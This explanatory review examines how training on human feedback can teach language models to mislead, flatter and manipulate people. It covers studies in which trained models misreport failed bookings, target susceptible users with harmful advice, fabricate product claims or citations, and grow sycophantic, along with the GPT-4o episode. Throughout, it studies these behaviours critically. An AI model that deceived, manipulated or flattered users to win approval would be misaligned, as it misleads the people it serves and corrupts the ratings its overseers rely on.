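*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after it has had this kind of training. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

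For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements. The study used two reward models for reading, one trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on simple tests.

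| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain them. Over all questions, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the reading task and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the trained model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

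This looks like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and other researchers have often cited it as such, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that in the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model being trained saw so little of it that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In about a third of the programming examples, the problem description was also cut short.

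*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* repeated the training for one setting, the reading task with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. With the newer model but the passages shortened as in the original, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The critique did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading setting or the programming experiment. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either, but the critique points out that the original paper does not mention this.

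The criticism doesn't affect the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it weakens the claim that standard training produces such models. The reading experiment was close to an extreme case of Lang's theory, in which the source of the reward sees none of the facts that make an answer right. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but we can't infer much from it about how often developers train on such a reward. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already had this effect in deployed products trained on user feedback.

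### Training on simulated user feedback

Training on ratings from ordinary users can reward a model for exploiting an individual rater's weaknesses, because a user's messages often reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the answer. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that annotators share.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that the simulated users had liked or disliked. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four of their settings:

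- In conversations resembling therapy, the model came to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful.
- When it failed to make a booking, it misreported the result or discouraged the user from booking.
- When users were unsure about a risky action, its advice made them more likely to take it.
- On political questions, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

At first, all the users rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy setting, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so they made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating nearly everyone else properly.

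Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what a model learns if the model can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and a harmful reply gains g in ratings from each of them and loses l from each other user. If the model can't tell the groups apart, the reply raises its average rating only when 0.02 × g is greater than 0.98 × l, so g must be more than 49 times l. If it can, it gives each group the reply that group rates best, and the group's size affects only how many examples the model has to learn from. In the experiment, the model could tell users apart by their background descriptions, and the result did not depend on describing anyone as gullible.

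The same fact makes the harm hard to find. A developer who reads 100 random conversations should expect only two with susceptible users. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users also scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It improved scores on the standard tests, however, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the model instead began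 discouraging users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They concede that the setting with risky actions was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small systems from 2024. The study shows that feedback from a small minority can be enough to produce targeted harm, but not how many real users give such feedback.

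Larger models could be either less or more likely to mislead people. A model that can usually do the task gains less reward from faking success, as the corrected reading experiment suggests. But it may also be better at detecting who is susceptible.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the closest later test of Lang's theory. In their simulated shop, the assistant could see product details but the customer could see only prices. They measured how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. When Llama-3-8B had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8 percent before training for immediate user satisfaction to 67.9 percent after. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

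Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. Training had changed these probabilities much less than it had changed the model's claims, so it seemed to have made the model less likely to report the facts without making it much worse at identifying them. Like the 2024 experiments, this study used small models, and another language model classified the claims.

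Developers have seen related problems with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to messages. In a live test, the version with the strongest weight on this signal received 28 percent more hearts, but its internal scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Excessive optimisation also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes another production chat system, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skipped it after useful clarifying questions. Its developers decided that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable for direct optimisation and used them only to help rank candidate answers. In both cases, real feedback rewarded something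 other than good answers, though neither case shows that a chatbot gave users false beliefs.

A study of invented references is less conclusive. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up, so Lang's theory would predict more of them after training. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to 12 openly available versions of language models. The fabrication rate was 56.7 percent in versions that had gone through post-training and 4.8 percent in those that had not. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether they existed, favored the post-trained output 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

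But Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction, that the increase would be largest where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, and the results did not show this. The increase might instead occur because post-trained models are better at following instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

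### Manipulation, persuasion and intent

An assistant can also change a rater's mind by giving good reasons. If it tells the tired woman that anaemia is common and treatable, and she switches from answer A to answer B, it has persuaded her. If it gets her to switch with an invented statistic, it has manipulated her, even though B is the better answer. Manipulation here means changing what someone judges or wants in a way they would not endorse if they understood it. The woman can accept that a fact about anaemia changed her mind, but not that an invented statistic did.

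Other definitions stress secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. This fits the booking example, where the woman doesn't know about the error or the rating that the assistant earns by hiding it. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that secrecy is only a proxy and can sometimes mislead. An assistant that openly plays on her guilt hides nothing, but she might still reject the method on reflection.

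Whether manipulation requires intent is more contested. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four dimensions, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. Intent also matters under the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques used "purposefully". People who think only beings with beliefs can have intentions may look to the designers' intentions instead. Liang and colleagues attribute this view to the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who define a language model's "bullshit" by what its designers intended. On this view, the assistant that hides booking errors might not be manipulating anyone, because its developers only wanted satisfied customers.

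A weaker notion of intent avoids questions about machine minds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates a misleading answer that occurs by chance from a systematic pattern that serves a purpose. Liang and colleagues similarly use "effective intent" to mean the outcomes that a system in fact prioritises.

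Planning is hard to establish, however. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, was often openly willing to deceive users for their own benefit, and only rarely stated a harmful motive. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

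Lang and colleagues follow a definition of deception that does not require intent, though they note that other researchers' definitions do. Under this definition, deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes accidents. In the booking example, one can test for this by asking whether the behaviour would survive training if raters saw everything. If the error were visible, hiding it would score −5 instead of 2.2, and training would discourage it. The behaviour therefore succeeds because of the false belief, regardless of what goes on inside the system.

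A rating based on a false belief distorts the learned reward by the same amount whether the system planned the deception or training merely selected for it. Intent still matters for legal responsibility and for predicting how a system will behave in situations unlike its training, since a system that plans to mislead could find new ways to do so.

Researchers can measure manipulation without settling the matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative methods and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Both measures are needed because manipulative attempts can fail and honest arguments can also change people's minds.

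The definition based on endorsement depends on what a person would accept if she understood how an answer had influenced her. Nobody can observe that directly, and the same is true of her informed preference. The definition also doesn't cover some bad answers. If the tired woman knows that answer A is mere reassurance and wants it anyway, nobody has manipulated her, but her approval may still reward an answer that leaves her anaemia untreated.

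## When people approve of answers that do not serve them

When the tired woman knowingly chooses reassurance, showing her more of what the assistant did would not change her rating. She has read the whole answer and likes it, even though it may leave her worse off.

Agreement is pleasant in itself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that people value thinking well of themselves and having others think well of them, and that an affirming answer provides this without requiring them to change. If the woman already suspected stress, answer A also agrees with her.

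She may also give the future little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A brings her comfort worth 2 tonight, while B brings her worry worth −1 tonight but leads to treatment worth 10 in a few months. Economists often describe impatient people with a rule in which what happens now counts in full and everything later counts for a fixed fraction. If her fraction is a quarter, B is worth −1 + 10/4 = 1.5 to her tonight, so she picks A. But if she were choosing today between answers that would arrive next month, the comfort and the worry would also count for only a quarter. A would then be worth 0.5 and B 2.25, so she would pick B. Economists call this present bias, and a tool that collects ratings on the spot records only the impatient choice.

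Even a patient person rates an answer before seeing its consequences. The woman gives her rating within minutes but may not learn what was wrong with her until months later, so the rating is at best a prediction of whether the answer will help her. Developers could ask people again once they know the outcome, but Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

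### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. They consider questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and mark each possible answer 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As explained earlier, ideal training under a KL penalty reweights answers by exp(r/λ). When λ is large, this is close to 1 + r/λ, which gives

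change in the rate of agreement ≈ (1/λ) × covariance of agreement and reward

The covariance between agreement and reward, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to score higher. If each answer either agrees or corrects, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap. Here p is the fraction of the starting model's answers that agree, and the reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones.

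Suppose the tired woman adds that she is sure it is only stress. The starting model agrees with her 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one, a gap that corresponds to a vote of only 55 to 45. The covariance between agreement and score is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, so at a λ of 1 the rate of agreement should rise by about 4 percentage points.

| λ | Agreement predicted by the approximation | Exact agreement |
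|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 114% | 96% |

The rate rises proportionally only at first, because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but by then a 55–45 preference has produced a model that nearly always agrees. The result also depends on the starting model. One that endorses the false belief only 1 percent of the time would reach about 7 percent at a λ of 0.1.

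Under strong optimisation, a few unusually high-scoring answers can make training increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 95 percent of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5 percent, perhaps the most charming ones, score 2. At a λ of 1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 30 to 29 percent. At a λ of 0.5, optimisation is stronger and agreement rises to 57 percent, because training now favours the few high-scoring answers much more heavily. A developer who checks only average scores could miss this.

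Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition. If they favour agreement 55–45 in nine pairs out of ten but correction 95–5 in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. The bias favours whatever the user believes, so a model trained on data from equal numbers of users on each side of a dispute can still learn to agree with all of them.

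Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up data from ordinary users would be riskier than ratings from paid annotators, who judge answers to other people's questions.

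Researchers tested whether existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with users. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's false suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N answers, agreement rose with N on those questions and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more often than it had before that training.

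These results support the step from reward to behaviour. The best-of-N result is partly expected, because selecting answers by a score that favours agreement will usually produce agreement. However, a gap measured on one model's answers also predicted the direction of change in another's. The step from raters to reward rests on the theory, because the experiment did not measure the bias of the raters whose preferences trained those reward models. The results also do not imply that training always increases sycophancy, since correction scored higher than agreement on most questions.

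Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer. In the example with equal scores within each group, the penalty is 0.2. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement, and somebody has to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia, but the correction doesn't help when the woman makes no claim and only wants comfort.

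### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

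Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because of the positive signals from users. It therefore judged the success of the training partly by ratings that resembled part of the training signal.

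OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

The episode shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, but not how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. User feedback also helped expose the problem. It was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when the company concluded, two days after the full release, that the model was misbehaving.

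### Experiments on approval and benefit

Controlled experiments can compare what people think of an answer with what it does to them. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. The news site The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

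Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effect of such answers. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of an affirming reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
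|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the affirming chatbot more and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed the effect on their judgement.

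The size of the preference is uncertain because participants saw either approval or disapproval, never a neutral reply. Part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. The harm is also partly a matter of interpretation. Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions immediately after the exchange and did not check whether any friendship suffered.

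In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed three to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unmodified for comparison. When a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the unmodified version 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others each used one to improve their emails.

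People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the unmodified one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the unmodified one. The unmodified version may have had little room to gain, since it already agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one test. A developer who followed these ratings would have a reason to keep the existing flattery but no reason to add more.

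The people who gave favourable ratings were not measurably worse off. The four groups changed their opinions about equally often, and a language model graded their final emails as similar in quality. With around 50 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences. Still, people who approve of less accurate answers are not always harmed by them. Someone chatting about the four-day week, for example, loses little if the assistant is too agreeable.

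People don't always prefer sycophantic answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Those with the less sycophantic one reported more improvement in the task and felt more engaged. When people can see whether they are making progress on a task, their ratings may reflect some of the benefit. But one participant ignored a direct correction from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory. Training on that rating would have penalised the correction.

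The participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected the answers they got. But people can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, and the average ratings for the more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. A thumbs-up button doesn't collect these ratings, so people may notice that an assistant is flattering them and still press the button.

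### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments choose the situations that people face, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked at what happens in ordinary use. They call a person "situationally disempowered" in so far as any of three things is true:

1. the person has a false picture of the world,
2. the person's judgements of good and bad do not reflect what they themselves value, or
3. what the person does, or has done for them, goes against those values.

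Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that is not her real view, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. The second and third parts of the definition depend on the person's own values, not on a list of what is good for everyone. "Values" here means deep principles that guide someone across many situations, so a passing wish for comfort does not count.

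A transcript seldom reveals such values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. The assistant most often risked distorting beliefs by sycophantically confirming what users already thought, and it seldom invented false information.

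The above-average share of thumbs-ups mentioned earlier comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. The pattern held for conversations with moderate or severe potential in all three categories and across all subject areas, so it is not only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and a rating covers a whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways.

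Some users regretted sending romantic partners or relatives messages that the assistant had scripted, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs-ups than average. When users regret a message, their own later judgement is evidence of a gap between what they approved of and what served them, so no outsider has to decide what is good for them. Regret can mislead too, since a person may regret an honest message only because the reply was unkind.

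Most users who had adopted false beliefs did not object. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most kept believing. Conversations with signs of this received more thumbs-ups than average. Waiting for these users to complain, or asking whether they were satisfied, would therefore not reveal the problem. Someone else has to know that the conspiracy does not exist, which requires an outside standard of fact. That is easier to defend than an outside standard of well-being.

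Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, their term for the kind of reward model developers use, would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected those that scored highest on a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. In the terms used by Shapira and colleagues, the relationship between disempowerment and reward was close to zero on average. This preference model did not reproduce the bias suggested by the thumbs-up data, but it did not correct for it either.

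In individual cases it sometimes scored the disempowering answer higher. One user, who had a report due and had not eaten by early afternoon, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". An answer that ordered the user to stop and eat scored 0.84. Another, which gave nearly the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best and asked what seemed doable, scored −0.14. The first answer hardly seems a serious threat to the user's autonomy, and a hungry, overwhelmed person may reasonably have wanted it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether it came with phrases deferring to the user.

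### A weakness of ratings or a wish to defer

That case fits the idea that the high ratings reflect what Sharma and colleagues call "a robust human desire to defer", rather than a weakness of short-term feedback. On this view, many people want someone else to decide, and would still want this after thinking about it. Their approval would then express a lasting preference, which an assistant would frustrate if it kept handing decisions back to them. The definition of disempowerment allows for this, because adults who choose to follow an authority are disempowered only if doing so leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with their values.

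Researchers cannot use the thumbs-up data to distinguish between these explanations, because both predict high ratings. They could instead ask people on a calm day how they want an assistant to treat them next month, such as whether it should give orders or options and whether it should contradict them. If the high ratings come from present bias, many people would ask for more challenge in advance than they reward at the time. If people really want to defer, their advance choices should match their ratings and stay the same after they learn how often the assistant is wrong.

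An experiment could also help separate deference from the enjoyment of agreement. People who want to defer should value firm instructions even when these go against their first opinion, whereas people who want agreement should like firm answers only when they match it. The experiment could give some participants firm agreement, others firm disagreement, and the rest a tentative version of one or the other. Existing experiments suggest that agreement matters a good deal, and their results don't look like deference to an adviser. Participants in Cheng's study preferred replies that took their side, and those in Naveed and Fain's gave lower ratings to the assistant that was more willing to contradict them.

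Most users with elaborate conspiracy theories in the Claude conversations probably already held those beliefs and wanted them confirmed, while users who asked for scripts and decisions were handing over a choice. The best evidence against a lasting wish to defer comes from users who later regretted handing over a choice, but they are few, and those who were content had little reason to come back and say so. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being, so continued use is weak evidence that it serves people.

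Even if a person's wish to defer passed all these tests, it would not settle what is in their interest, because the theories of well-being disagree about such a wish. A wish can also last because a person has few alternatives. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy reliance on the assistant, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Such a user might calmly and consistently prefer to let the assistant decide because they have nobody else to ask.

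## How people's wants adapt to what is available to them

An adaptive preference is one that forms or changes in response to the options a person has, typically poor ones. For example, a user who lets an assistant decide because there is nobody else to ask may eventually stop wanting anyone else. Unlike an impatient click, such a preference can last for years, and the person may calmly repeat it whenever asked. Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because they adapt, and adds that a system that follows them may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

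### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its modern form in "Sour grapes", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). His book *Sour Grapes*, published a year later, has a chapter on the same problem. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes does not harm it, because it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them because it could not have them. Elster therefore asks why anyone should choose between options based on wants that those options produced.

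Elster explains the change by a psychological drive. It is hard to live with many wants one cannot satisfy, and people relieve the tension by lowering their opinion of whatever is out of reach. He draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. People don't decide to change, because the process takes place, in Elster's words, "behind my back". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this as one type of adaptation. In a broader sense, people have adapted whenever they feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant.

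Elster distinguishes sour grapes from several things that resemble it, including deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains herself to want only what she can have ends up, like the fox, with wants that fit her options. But she chose to change her wants, whereas the fox's wants change without its choosing. The results can also differ. People who plan their characters usually try to value what they have more highly, while sour grapes lowers the value of what they lack, often so far that they want less than they could get. In Elster's example of a disappointing marriage, a man can either dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted. Elster concedes that, in general, the two can be distinguished only by how the wants changed.

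Learning also changes wants. Elster takes from Amartya Sen the case of a farm labourer who would rather not move to the city, even for higher pay. If he moves and comes to prefer the city because he has learned what it offers, that preference should survive a return to the countryside, and Elster thinks it should then count for more than the old one. If he prefers the city only because he has grown used to it, going back will restore his old preference. In that case he prefers whichever place he is used to, and neither preference is much of a reason to live in one place rather than the other. Elster adds that a lasting change doesn't prove that someone has learned anything, since addiction can also be irreversible.

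In precommitment, a person first wants something and then removes the options that conflict with it. Some couples, for example, marry so that they cannot leave each other on a whim. Their options match their wants because they chose the restriction, although Elster sees a risk that the want will later depend on it.

Sour grapes also differs from wishful thinking, which changes what someone believes about the situation. A man who misses a promotion may falsely believe that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or decide that the job was never worth having, which is sour grapes. This difference matters for anyone trying to improve ratings, because better information can correct the false belief, but the man who no longer values the job may have all his facts right. Elster calls it manipulation when someone else shapes a want on purpose, as an AI system might. Although contented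 subjects are convenient for their rulers, he thinks they become content because they would find discontent unbearable.

### An option that closes and reopens

Suppose the tired woman can take a health worry to a clinic, a pharmacist or a chat assistant, and ranks them in that order. The clinic then closes for two years. Her ranking might develop in several ways.

| What happens to her wants | Clinic open | Clinic closed | Clinic reopened |
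|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | clinic, pharmacist, assistant | clinic, pharmacist, assistant | clinic, pharmacist, assistant |
| They adapt | clinic, pharmacist, assistant | pharmacist, assistant, clinic | clinic, pharmacist, assistant |
| She learns that the pharmacist serves her better | clinic, pharmacist, assistant | pharmacist, clinic, assistant | pharmacist, clinic, assistant |
| She trains herself to value the pharmacist as highly | clinic, pharmacist, assistant | clinic and pharmacist equal, then assistant | clinic and pharmacist equal, then assistant |

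If her wants stay the same, she uses the pharmacist during the closure but would still rather see a doctor. Someone who met her only during those two years could not easily tell adaptation from learning, because in both cases she prefers the pharmacist to the clinic. Her preference after the clinic reopens distinguishes the two. The reopening can also free her from adaptation altogether, and she might then want something that even the clinic does not offer, such as a specialist. Elster treats wanting something unavailable as a sign that the available options did not produce the want.

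He proposes a test for whether wants are autonomous, meaning a person's own in the relevant sense. Write x P₁ y if she strictly prefers x to y when her options are S₁, and x P₂ y if she does so when they are S₂. Then

there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x

The test allows ties, because nobody needs to make fine distinctions between things that are out of reach. The woman who trains herself therefore passes, but the one who adapts fails because she used to prefer the clinic to the assistant and now prefers the assistant. In Elster's grimmest example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than free. Learning also fails the test, although Elster welcomes it, so the test works only alongside evidence about what people prefer when the option returns.

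Raters' mistakes can also look like a reversal of preference. If raters record the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, an unchanged preference will appear to reverse between two occasions in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases. A developer would need many judgements under each set of options to detect adaptation.

The clinic's closure can change the learned reward by changing how people vote. Suppose 70 of 100 people in the town prefer answer B, the advice to have a blood test, while the clinic is open, but only 30 do once it has closed. B's learned reward then goes from 0.85 above A's to 0.85 below it. Part of this change is sensible, since advice to see a doctor is of little use where nobody can see one. Adaptation is the part that remains when the developer asks people to assume they could get an appointment tomorrow. A reward model trained on the votes alone cannot separate the two,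 and the resulting assistant may also steer users away from blood tests in towns where the clinic never closed.

### Satisfaction among the deprived

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction because people's wants adapt to what is available to them. If satisfaction means the share of a person's wants that are fulfilled, someone who fulfils four wants out of ten scores 40 percent. If she gives up the six she cannot fulfil, she scores 100 percent, though nothing else in her life has improved.

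In their introduction to the volume with Elster's essay, Sen and Williams write that a person may lack the courage to want freedom under a severely oppressive regime, or lack the experience to think of wanting it. Freedom can then be valuable to her even if she does not want it. One of Sen's best-known cases is a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers reported poor or indifferent health, but hardly any widows did. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument*, a paper in bioethics, attributes to both Sen and Nussbaum the view that deprivation can impair people's ability to judge their own welfare. On this view, a woman's willingness to stay in an abusive relationship is poor evidence that staying is good for her.

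Nussbaum criticizes what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences should have equal standing in politics. She argues that this view rules out a radical critique of unjust institutions, because the people who live under them may have come to accept them. She and Sen would instead look at people's capabilities, what they are actually able to do and be.

Satisfaction can also fall when people's prospects improve. *The American Soldier*, a 1940s study of United States servicemen, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests another possible explanation, that soldiers with no real chance of promotion had stopped wanting it, while those with a chance had started wanting it again.

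Elster applies this to the Industrial Revolution. The example below compares a pre-industrial society, an industrial one, and a richer industrial one that people can imagine but do not have. Its numbers are invented to fit his assumptions and give the total satisfaction each society would provide.

| | Pre-industrial | Industrial | Richer industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
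| Judged by industrial wants | 5 | 8 | 12 |

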